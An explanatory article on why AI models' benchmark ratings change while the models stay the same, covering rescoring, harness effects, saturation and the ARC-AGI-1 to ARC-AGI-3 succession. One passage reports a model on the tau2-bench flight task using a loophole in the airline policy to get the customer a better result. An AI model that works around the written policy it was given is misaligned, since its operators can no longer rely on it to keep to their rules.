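# Re-rating AI models when benchmarks and level schemes change

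## How can a model's rating change when the model has not?

AI developers, research institutes and public leaderboard operators rate AI models by testing them. The rating may be a score (80%), a rank (third on a leaderboard) or a named level ("Expert"). A re-rating is a change in that rating while the model, a trained program with fixed parameters, stays the same. Re-ratings occur because every rating depends on a test, the software that runs it, a scale and someone's interpretation of the result, and people revise all of these after a model's release.

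### Benchmarks, baselines and levels

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines it more fully as a dataset and a metric, understood as representing some task or ability, that a research community has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses nearly the same wording. The metric combines the successes and failures into one score. The phrase "understood as representing" is important because the makers of a test with 100 mathematics problems may claim that it measures mathematical reasoning, but the scoring rule cannot guarantee that the problems represent that ability. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures.

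*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines the terms used here. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and the logic that scores it is a grader. The harness is the software around a model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. An evaluation of an "agent", meaning a model that acts through tools over many steps, therefore always tests the model and the harness together.

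To compare a model's score with human ability, testers need a human baseline, which is the performance of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), this means the same instructions, response format and access to external tools. Testers have chosen very different groups of people for their baselines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on software tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. ARC Prize, which makes the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, tested about 500 members of the general public for its latest set. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on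 ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level of a game is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. That is probably a harder standard than the median of everyone who tried, since it excludes players who gave up. Because these baselines differ, a model can easily score above one and below another.

A level scheme is an ordered set of named capability or risk levels with a criterion for each, and a placement assigns a system to one of those levels. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes such a scheme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises its criteria: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert"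 at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The level below these, "Emerging", is on a par with unskilled humans and includes the general language models of about 2024.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models bunch together well below the maximum and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. It also distinguishes saturation from human-level performance, because a benchmark may still rank models well after they reach that level. On the paper's index, 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks show high or very high saturation, but the index measures only how closely the top five scores bunch together, so it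 can also be high for a test that no model has come close to solving.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, measure the room left at the top. Their anti-saturation score runs from 0 (used up) to 1 (untouched):

$$S_{AS} = 0.8\,S_{Sta} + 0.2\,S_{Dyn}$$

$S_{Sta}$ is one minus the mean score on the benchmark, with stronger models weighted more heavily. The weights come from the models' results on all the other benchmarks, so the calculation isn't circular. $S_{Dyn}$ is one minus the mean score that a straight trend line predicts for 30 days ahead. If the weighted and plain means are both 80% and scores are rising by 0.1 percentage points per day, $S_{Sta}$ is 0.20, $S_{Dyn}$ is 0.17, and the benchmark gets 0.194. Zhu and colleagues used the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 to calculate values of 0.0865 for GSM8K (school mathematics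 problems), 0.1193 for MMLU (multiple-choice general knowledge questions), and 0.6299 for Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions).

The measure treats a perfect score as attainable, but it may not be. Anthropic defines saturation as the point where an agent passes all the solvable tasks. If the answer key is wrong for 10 of 100 tasks, a model that answers every task correctly scores 90%, and the apparent headroom of 0.10 comes entirely from errors in the key.

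Akhtar and colleagues point out that scores on a valid test may saturate, or cluster near the maximum, simply because models have mastered the task. They call for revising or expanding a test when it has become too coarse to show differences that still exist.

### One model, several ratings

Suppose a model solves 80 of the 100 mathematics problems in a benchmark. The benchmark's makers publish a level scheme in which a score of at least 75% earns the label "Proficient", so the model is Proficient.

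The 80 is a little uncertain. The standard error of a proportion is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100} = 0.04$, so chance alone could easily have produced 76 or 84 on another 100 problems of the same kind.

The most visible way to re-rate a model is through a successor benchmark, which the makers of an older test issue to replace it or extend its range. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a benchmark is already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch, and that designers should aim for a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. The makers of the invented test follow this advice and write 100 much harder problems. The model solves 8 of them, so the leaderboard now shows 8% where it used to show 80%.

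The makers can instead keep the problems and check their answer key. Grading the same answers again with a corrected key or grader is called rescoring, and it doesn't require running the model again. If 5 of the model's 20 failures turn out to be right answers, and 2 of its 80 successes turn out to be wrong answers that matched errors in the key, its score rises from 80 to 83. The rating also depends on which repair the makers choose. If they delete 10 faulty problems instead, and the model had got credit for 1 of them, its score is 79 out of 90, or about 88%.

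The corrections can be far larger in practice. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. The grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random elements that could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic's staff fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much of the gain came from the fixes and how much from the new harness.

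Changing the harness alone can change a model's rating, though in this case the testers have to run the model again. If the new harness lets the invented model keep its working from one step to the next, the model might solve 91 problems. Harness changes have had much bigger effects on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize also found that the harness made a large difference when it tested a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's own minimal harness and 99.9% under one that uses OpenAI's context-management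 features.

A change in how scores are calculated can change a model's rating, even if no one reruns the model or corrects an answer. Suppose that 60 of the 100 problems are easy and 40 are hard, and that the model solved 56 of the easy ones and 24 of the hard ones. If the makers decide to count hard problems double, its score falls from 80% to 74% (104 points out of 140), and it loses its Proficient label because the bar is 75%. METR makes a similar choice in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, where it gives each task less weight the more tasks there are in its family, so that large families don't dominate the average. Scores also depend on how repeated trials are counted. A leaderboard could defensibly report how often an agent passes a single trial, all three of three trials, or at least one of the three. By Anthropic's arithmetic, an agent that passes a single trial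 75% of the time will pass all three about 42% of the time and at least one about 98% of the time.

Labels are especially sensitive because a small shift can move a result across a boundary. Akhtar and colleagues show this with their saturation index, which rates benchmarks rather than models. The index is $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the scores of the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. If the top model on the invented benchmark scores 80% and the fifth scores 70%, and all 100 problems count towards the standard error, the index is 0.07, which is labelled "low" saturation. Akhtar and colleagues prefer to count only the square root of the number of tasks, so that very large test sets don't dominate the comparison. With 10 effective problems instead of 100, the index is 0.76 and the label is "high". When they made the equivalent switch across their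 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% kept the same label, although the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92).

The makers can also change a level's definition while every score stays the same. If they raise the bar for Proficient from 75% to 85%, a model that scored 80 no longer qualifies. They can also change the group that the model is compared with. A score of 80 might meet the criterion "better than the median adult" but fall well short of "better than the median mathematician". These changes matter in practice when the level is a capability threshold, which triggers protective measures under a developer's safety policy when a model reaches it. If the developer moves the threshold, the same model may need more safeguards or fewer.

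Finally, the problems, the key, the harness, the scale and the levels may all stay the same while people's interpretation of the result changes. Suppose somebody finds 30 of the 100 problems, with solutions, on web pages that predate the model's training, and the model solved all 30. Its score is still 80, but a reader who took that as evidence of reasoning now has reason to look at the other 70 problems, of which it solved 50. The interpretation can also become more favorable. Anthropic mentions a flight-booking task in the benchmark τ2-bench that Opus 4.5 failed under the written criteria because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the task was meant to test obedience to the policy or service to the customer.

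### A lower score and a withdrawn verdict

The invented model's 80% on the original benchmark and 8% on its successor are both correct, because they measure different things. But when the checkers find errors in the answer key, the claim that the model solved 80 problems was false all along, and they have to retract it. News reports can present either the lower score or the retraction as a downgrade.

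Coverage of ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the original ARC-AGI puzzles, is an example of the former. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* listed Claude 3.7 at 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.3%, and reported that a human panel had vastly outperformed the AI systems. ARC Prize (2025) had designed the new puzzles to be harder for AI but about as easy for people, and the low scores did not invalidate any results on the older puzzles.

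TNW, a technology news site, withdrew a comparison between two models, unusually without a new test or a corrected score. Its launch coverage of GPT-6 Astra had compared that model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the site acknowledged that the two figures came from different harnesses. Each score is still valid under its own conditions, but the two are not comparable.

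Writing the old verdict out in full helps show whether it is still true. "The model solved 80 of the 100 problems in the first version, under the original harness" remains true after a successor benchmark, a new harness, a reweighted scale or a rewritten level. Only the discovery of a grading error can overturn it. "The model is Proficient" may stop being true, because it doesn't say which edition of the scheme it refers to. After a rewrite, the scheme's owners may reassess old placements, let them stand with a date attached, or leave the matter open. If they leave it open, readers cannot tell whether the verdict still holds.

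### When is a changed standard justified?

A change in a model's rating does not show whether the standard should have changed. People often complain that standards in AI shift too freely. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, calls the term AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", whose criteria change as systems master tasks that people once thought required human intellect.

Criterion refinement means changing a standard because it demonstrably failed to measure what it was meant to measure. Goalpost-moving means changing a standard because a system met it, without an independent reason. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes the AI effect as a reclassification, in which people assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then decide that it does not once a machine succeeds.

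## What happened to models' standing when ARC-AGI-1 gave way to ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3?

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher, published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making every object fall to the bottom. The solver gets two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 × 30 cells and ten colours.

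Chollet wanted to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, separately from knowledge. He defined general intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so a test of it had to be one nobody could prepare for. He made every task unique and limited the knowledge it required to basics such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist.

Language models did badly on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for years. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score by any method stayed at about 34% until early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. The winners of a 2024 contest then reached 53.5% with a program that adapted itself to each puzzle during the test.

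In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an unreleased OpenAI system, now known as o3-preview, on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which it keeps off the web but sends to companies' models for testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. OpenAI had trained the system on 75% of the public training tasks. ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so it could not tell how much the training helped.

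The recorded cost of this run has also changed. OpenAI had published no price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize estimated the cost from the prices of other OpenAI models. In March 2025 the estimate for the cheaper setting was about $200 per task, and it fell to $26 when ARC Prize later switched to another model's price. The run had qualified for the public leaderboard because it cost less than $10,000. Its 100 tasks would have cost $20,000 at the first estimate and $2,600 at the second.

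ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough but did not think o3-preview was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. It concluded that ARC-AGI-1 was saturating, partly because a combination of contest programs that used little computing power could score 81% on the private tasks. It forecast that o3 might score below 30% on the next version even with high computing power, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training.

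### Two systems called o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 is a different model from the one that scored 75.7%, so the gap of more than 20 points does not mean that one model got worse. The released model has less computing power available for each question, accepts images as well as text, and was trained further for chat and other products. OpenAI also said it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI tasks.

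At medium effort the model answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. The missing answers can't explain the gap, since seven more correct answers would have raised the score only to 60%. At high effort the model answered 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize kept this result off the leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first.

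The shared name also confuses comparisons between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When ARC-AGI-2 launched, the news site The Decoder reported that "o3-low" had fallen from 75.7% to roughly 4%. Both figures belong to o3-preview, and the 4% was an estimate that ARC Prize based on old tasks carried over to the new test. At medium effort, the released o3 scored 53.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, but neither it nor o3-preview got worse between the two tests.

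### What was wrong with ARC-AGI-1

Chollet and colleagues give several reasons for replacing ARC-AGI-1, one of which is that nearly half its tasks might reward computing power more than reasoning. They infer this from the first public contest, in 2020, where the best single entry solved 20% of the private tasks but all the entries combined solved 49%. The successful teams mostly used brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduces the examples. The inference is fair as a claim about the tasks, but no single 2020 program came close to solving 49% of them.

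The same 100 private tasks had also been in use for too long. They served four contests between 2020 and 2024, and the organisers disclosed an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A team that changes its program and sees its score rise learns a little about the hidden tasks, so over thousands of submissions, programs can become fitted to those particular tasks. Chollet and colleagues call this a substantial risk but do not measure how much it raised scores.

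There was little evidence about human ability, because only two people had tried the private tasks in the makers' initial testing. They scored 97% and 98%. The public evaluation tasks also seemed easier than the private ones. Consistent with this, o3-preview scored 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones at the same setting.

### How ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-2

The makers began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, three years before the o3-preview result, and launched it in March 2025. They kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but made the rules more complex. A task may combine several interacting rules, require a long series of steps, or apply a rule differently depending on something else in the grid. Each of the three evaluation sets (public, semi-private and private) contains 120 tasks.

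In supervised sessions, 407 members of the general public made 13,405 attempts at candidate test grids, with between two and ten people attempting each task. ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people solved it within two tries. Its claim that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means that every task passed this filter, not that any one person solved them all. The Decoder wrongly attributed the 100% to a panel of ten experts.

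The average person did much less well, and ARC Prize has published three different averages. Its launch page gives 60% without showing the calculation, and testing continued until May 2025. In the later paper, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when the results are aggregated by task. The paper does not explain why the last two figures differ, but uneven numbers of attempts could produce such a gap. Suppose all four people who try an easy task succeed, but only five of the ten who try a hard task do. Nine of the 14 attempts succeed, or 64%, but the average of the two tasks' success rates is 75%.

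ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-2 tasks as having "the same relative ease for humans". The success rates on the launch page support this, with humans averaging 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, although the ARC-AGI-1 figure comes from public tasks. The new tasks take people longer, however. ARC Prize puts the average time for ARC-AGI-1 at about 30 seconds and gives two estimates for ARC-AGI-2, 2.7 minutes and about 5 minutes.

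To some extent, the makers chose tasks because current models failed them. The launch page lists new tasks designed to challenge AI reasoning systems, based on a study of where those systems struggle. The makers also removed every task that an entry in the 2020 contest had solved. But the selection procedure in the paper checks candidates for human success, matched difficulty across the sets and overlap with other tasks, and has no step for discarding those that a 2025 model had solved. The low starting scores are therefore partly a product of the design. They show that models had particular weaknesses, but not how common such weaknesses are among all the puzzles that people find easy.

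### Scores at the floor

Chollet and colleagues list seven systems' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as of May 2025. The last column shows the ARC-AGI-2 percentage as a number of tasks out of 120.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Equivalent in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% | 3.6 |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | 3.6 |
| ARChitects (2024 contest winner) | 56.0% | 2.5% | 3.0 |
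| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% | 2.9 |
| Icecuber (2020 contest winner) | 17.0% | 1.6% | 1.9 |
| o1-pro (low) | 23.3% | 0.9% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.1 |

The systems score between 17% and 56% on ARC-AGI-1, but on ARC-AGI-2 the first and last are only about two and a half tasks apart. The standard error of a 3.0% score on 120 tasks is $\sqrt{0.03 \times 0.97 / 120} \approx 0.016$, or 1.6 percentage points, so most of the ARC-AGI-2 ranking could be due to chance. This is a floor effect, the opposite of saturation, in which a test is so hard that systems of quite different ability all score close to zero.

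Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as meaningful, and they advise against reading them literally. A literal reading would put o3-mini level with o3, which beat it by 18.5 points on ARC-AGI-1, and would put a search program from 2020 ahead of o1-pro. Scores this low can also change between listings. ARC Prize listed o3-mini at high effort at 0.0% on its March 2025 launch page and at 3.0% in the table two months later. ARC Prize therefore kept using ARC-AGI-1 for these models, and in April 2025 called it the more sensitive of the two benchmarks.

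The models kept their ARC-AGI-1 scores but lost most of their visible ranking. ARC Prize's December 2024 forecast held in a loose sense, since the released o3 stayed far below 30%, but the forecast was about the preview system, which used much more computing power.

### From 3% to 95%

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records 24% for the winner of the 2025 contest, 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and 54% for a system from the company Poetiq, which had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions. Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per task and Poetiq's system $30, while the contest allowed only about $50 of computing for a whole submission. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists a score of 95.0% for that model.

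These scores come from newer and mostly stronger systems, so they don't restore the standing of the models that scored 3% in 2025. But they show that the weaknesses ARC Prize designed the tasks around were temporary.

ARC Prize believes that part of the rise came from training on similar puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how this could happen without anyone seeing the private tasks. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, few private tasks would be unfamiliar. As evidence, the paper cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct ARC-AGI colour codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI.

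That is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material. It is much weaker evidence that this exposure explains the score, because a model could learn the colour codes in training and still solve a new puzzle by reasoning. The paper does not settle whether developers included the material deliberately.

A result from outside the large laboratories complicates the claim that ARC-AGI-2 resists search. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. This search is more selective than brute force, and the public tasks are not the semi-private ones, but 13.33%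 is still more than four times o3's score in May 2025. Combined with the winning program from the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

### From puzzles to games

ARC Prize was already working on a third test, ARC-AGI-3, when it announced the o3-preview result, before ARC-AGI-2 had launched. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, calls ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since 2019. The new test came out in March 2026 and replaces the static puzzles with 135 small games. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click a cell. The player gets no explanation of the controls or the goal, and has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then get through increasingly difficult levels.

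The scoring changed as well. On the earlier tests a system solved a task or it did not, but ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many actions it needed. In the launch version, if the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the model takes $a_l$, the level score $S_l$ and the game score $E$ are

$$S_l = \min\left(1, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{\sum_l l\,S_l}{\sum_l l}$$

A model that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25% for the level, not 50%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level is worth 1/15 of the game's score and the last 5/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

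These rules make very low scores likely for weak players. ARC Prize stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, right at that limit, would score 4% of 1/15, or about 0.27%. The best models at launch scored about that much, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 at 0.26% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 0.25%.

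ARC Prize again states that humans can solve 100% of the environments, and this figure again results from how it selected them. It kept a game only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the counts for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. Across the public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42%), and ARC Prize designed these games to be easier than the private ones.

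### A new baseline and a new leader

ARC Prize changed the scoring three weeks after the launch, on 14 April according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The original baseline for each level was the second-best human result. ARC Prize found that on at least one level an unlucky early choice could put that result out of reach, however well someone played afterwards. It also found that a player could easily beat the baseline on nearly every level and still score below 100% because of one weak result. The revision made the median human result the baseline for each level and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very good result on one level can make up for a poor result on another.

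Suppose the second-best person finished a level in 20 actions, the median person in 30, and a model in 60. The model's score for that level rises from 11% to 25%, although it made the same moves.

ARC Prize described the overall effect as a marginal increase of about 0.5 percentage points for both humans and AI, but this was enough to change the order of the models because they all scored below 1%. In the recalculated launch table, Opus 4.6 moves from third place to first, with 0.50% instead of 0.25%. This is strictly a re-rating, but it means little because all the scores were close to zero. The next results were no easier to interpret. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, lower than Opus 4.6.

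The recordings of the games were more informative than the scores. ARC Prize found that the models often understood what a single action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. They also mistook the new games for familiar ones from their training data.

On the day it changed the scoring, ARC Prize also issued new versions of 15 of the 25 public games. Public scores from before and after that date are therefore based on different game versions as well as different formulas. The changelog listed no further scoring change as of late November 2026.

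### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Scores rose from near zero in the summer of 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness.

At launch, ARC Prize had ruled out harnesses for official scores on the grounds that a harness can contain much of the solution. It gave every model the same short prompt and carried the model's replies forward from turn to turn. In one game, a harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such a harness mainly reflects its designers' knowledge of particular games.

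The two harnesses in the Astra test contain no such knowledge. Under the standard harness, the model has to write down anything it will need later. The provider adapter adds OpenAI's context-management features, so the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between turns. Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort under the standard harness, but between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting under the adapter. As TNW pointed out, Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" under the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort under the standard harness by 34 points. The highest-scoring adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 under the standard harness.

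ARC Prize treats the two results as measures of different things. The standard harness tests all companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Both positions are reasonable, though the adapter seems closer to the conditions of the human tests, since people remember earlier moves without having to write them down. ARC Prize now publishes both figures with labels, a considerable change from its launch policy.

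The label matters most when someone compares models. The Astra score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%, not the 99.9% that TNW first used. Buntz (2026) gave both results in the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

Scores on the public games are even less reliable. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) lists self-reported public scores of 95.5% to 100% for several systems, including 99.99% for GPT-5.5 with a provider adapter. The same model scored 0.43% on the semi-private games. Both the harness and the games differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. To show why it excludes public scores from its official leaderboard, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

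The same paper reports 16.53% for its own system on the hidden contest games, where programs run on a single graphics processor for nine hours without internet access. Two earlier prize-winning entries had scored 1.21% and 0.87%. ARC-AGI-3 still separates systems well under contest conditions, although the Astra result alone might suggest that the benchmark was finished.

### What ARC Prize concludes about AGI

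ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has passed the human baseline on the benchmark's measure of efficiency. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to complete the games, but it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

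ARC Prize regards Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but is "not claiming that it is AGI". It notes that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it also said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, as it had said in 2024 that passing ARC-AGI-1 would not.

ARC Prize's general criterion for AGI has stayed fairly steady over this period. In December 2024 it wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. No single benchmark can show that this has happened, because someone may always find another such task. The ARC-AGI-3 paper accepts this and calls the remaining gap between AI and humans "definitionally a moving target". That does not settle whether each new test is justified.

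ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger already include a design for extending their program to ARC-AGI-4, which they describe as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test may be harder to score because innovations have no answer key, while the earlier tests used grids that are either right or wrong and games that have a final level.

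## Do corrected benchmarks raise or lower old scores?

ARC Prize replaced its puzzles with harder ones, but benchmark makers also repair tests they intend to keep. When researchers have scored the same model before and after a repair, the score has usually risen, because most faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. But some corrections lower scores, because the old grader gave credit for incomplete work or left failures out of the count.

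### Grading old answers again

A model's existing answers can be rescored only if the benchmark repair leaves the question unchanged. Xiao and Cai (2026) apply this rule in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, an audit of nine benchmarks that test whether AI systems can apply written policies, such as tax rules, to individual cases. The policy, the question and the facts of the case must all stay the same. If the repair adds missing text or changes what the question asks, the model has to answer again.

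The answer key for the RuleArena Tax benchmark contained an error. On one line of the tax form, taxpayers must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. In one case the result was −$1,090, and the program that generated the key carried the negative number forward, so the key gave a refund of $387 where the form required a payment of $703. The grader therefore rejected the correct answer. Applying the zero rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

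In another tax test, LegalBench SARA, the fault was in the grader, which deleted decimal points before reading an amount. It read one model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although the reference answer was $259,487 and the grader was supposed to allow an error of about 10%. It also rejected every answer in the four of 96 cases where the correct amount was zero.

The correction to ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, worked in the opposite direction. The official grader skipped any question for which a model had submitted no valid answer, so the model lost nothing by failing to answer. Xiao and Cai counted these questions as zero. They then rescored unchanged answers from three models on all three benchmarks:

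| Benchmark | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax | 69.7% → 74.7% | 80.3% → 87.0% | 65.0% → 73.3% |
| LegalBench SARA | 8.3% → 94.8% | 9.4% → 90.6% | 8.3% → 91.7% |
| ConditionalQA | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

The drops in score on ConditionalQA depend partly on Xiao and Cai's set-up. They required answers in a fixed data format, and Luna failed to return a usable entry for 24 of the 285 questions and Gemma for 53. When Xiao and Cai rescored complete sets of answers from an earlier study, the results did not change.

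Other faults that the audit found probably make scores too high, but nobody has measured by how much. In one task from TheAgentCompany, an agent must tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether the budget covers it. The grader checks only the cost, so it gave full credit to replies that were wrong about the budget. Xiao and Cai wrote those replies themselves to test the grader, so the test doesn't show how often real agents benefit from this fault.

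An experiment with the legal benchmark OpenExempt shows that models must be rerun when a question changes, because regrading their old answers can't show how they would answer the new one. Some OpenExempt tasks supply intermediate amounts as if they were already solved steps, and some of these amounts are too low. Xiao and Cai wrote an amended version of 69 tasks and ran three models with the original amounts, with corrected amounts, and with none. The correction raised Haiku from 50 right answers to 68 and Luna from 66 to 68, while Gemma fell from 65 to 64. Without any supplied amounts, all three models got all 69 right.

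Some benchmark errors have no clear fix. PolicyGuardBench tests whether models can tell if an agent's actions broke a policy. Its stricter test set contains 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong on at least 61 of the 11,545 records. The conflicts alone do not show which labels are wrong.

### GPT-4 on the corrected WorkBench

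WorkBench tests AI agents on 690 simulated office tasks, such as handling email, meetings and customer records. The grader compares the final state of the office's databases with the correct one. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrected the 2024 benchmark and ran GPT-4 on both versions in the same way. The model scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. The 43% published in 2024 comes from a separate run, so the corrections don't explain the difference between 43% and 49%.

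Many of the faults penalised agents for doing what the task asked:

- The grader rejected some correct charts because their filenames contained a different end date. This affected 56 tasks.
- Ten email tasks displayed line breaks as code, so an agent that copied the text exactly failed.
- Some prompts said "more than" when the key had been calculated for "less than".
- One task asked the agent to postpone a meeting, which would have made it end at 18:30, although the instructions banned meetings after 18:00. An agent that refused got no credit.
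- Some tasks asked the agent to find the person with the fewest assignments, but the search tool returned only five results. Styles and Miller raised the limit to 200.

According to Styles and Miller, the wording or correct answer changed for 56 tasks, or 8%. Including other fixes that let correct attempts pass raises the share to about 14%. These totals are hard to reconcile with the chart fix, which alone affects 56 tasks without changing the answer key.

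Styles and Miller attribute the eight-point gain to a fairer test, since the model was the same. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is about three times its standard error if the 690 tasks are independent. However, the tasks come from templates with ten tasks each, so they probably provide less information than independent tasks would. The new version also describes the tools more clearly, listing the permitted values and the limits on results, which may help an agent even on tasks that had no error. Whether that makes the test fairer or just easier depends on whether the agent was supposed to discover these rules by trial and error.

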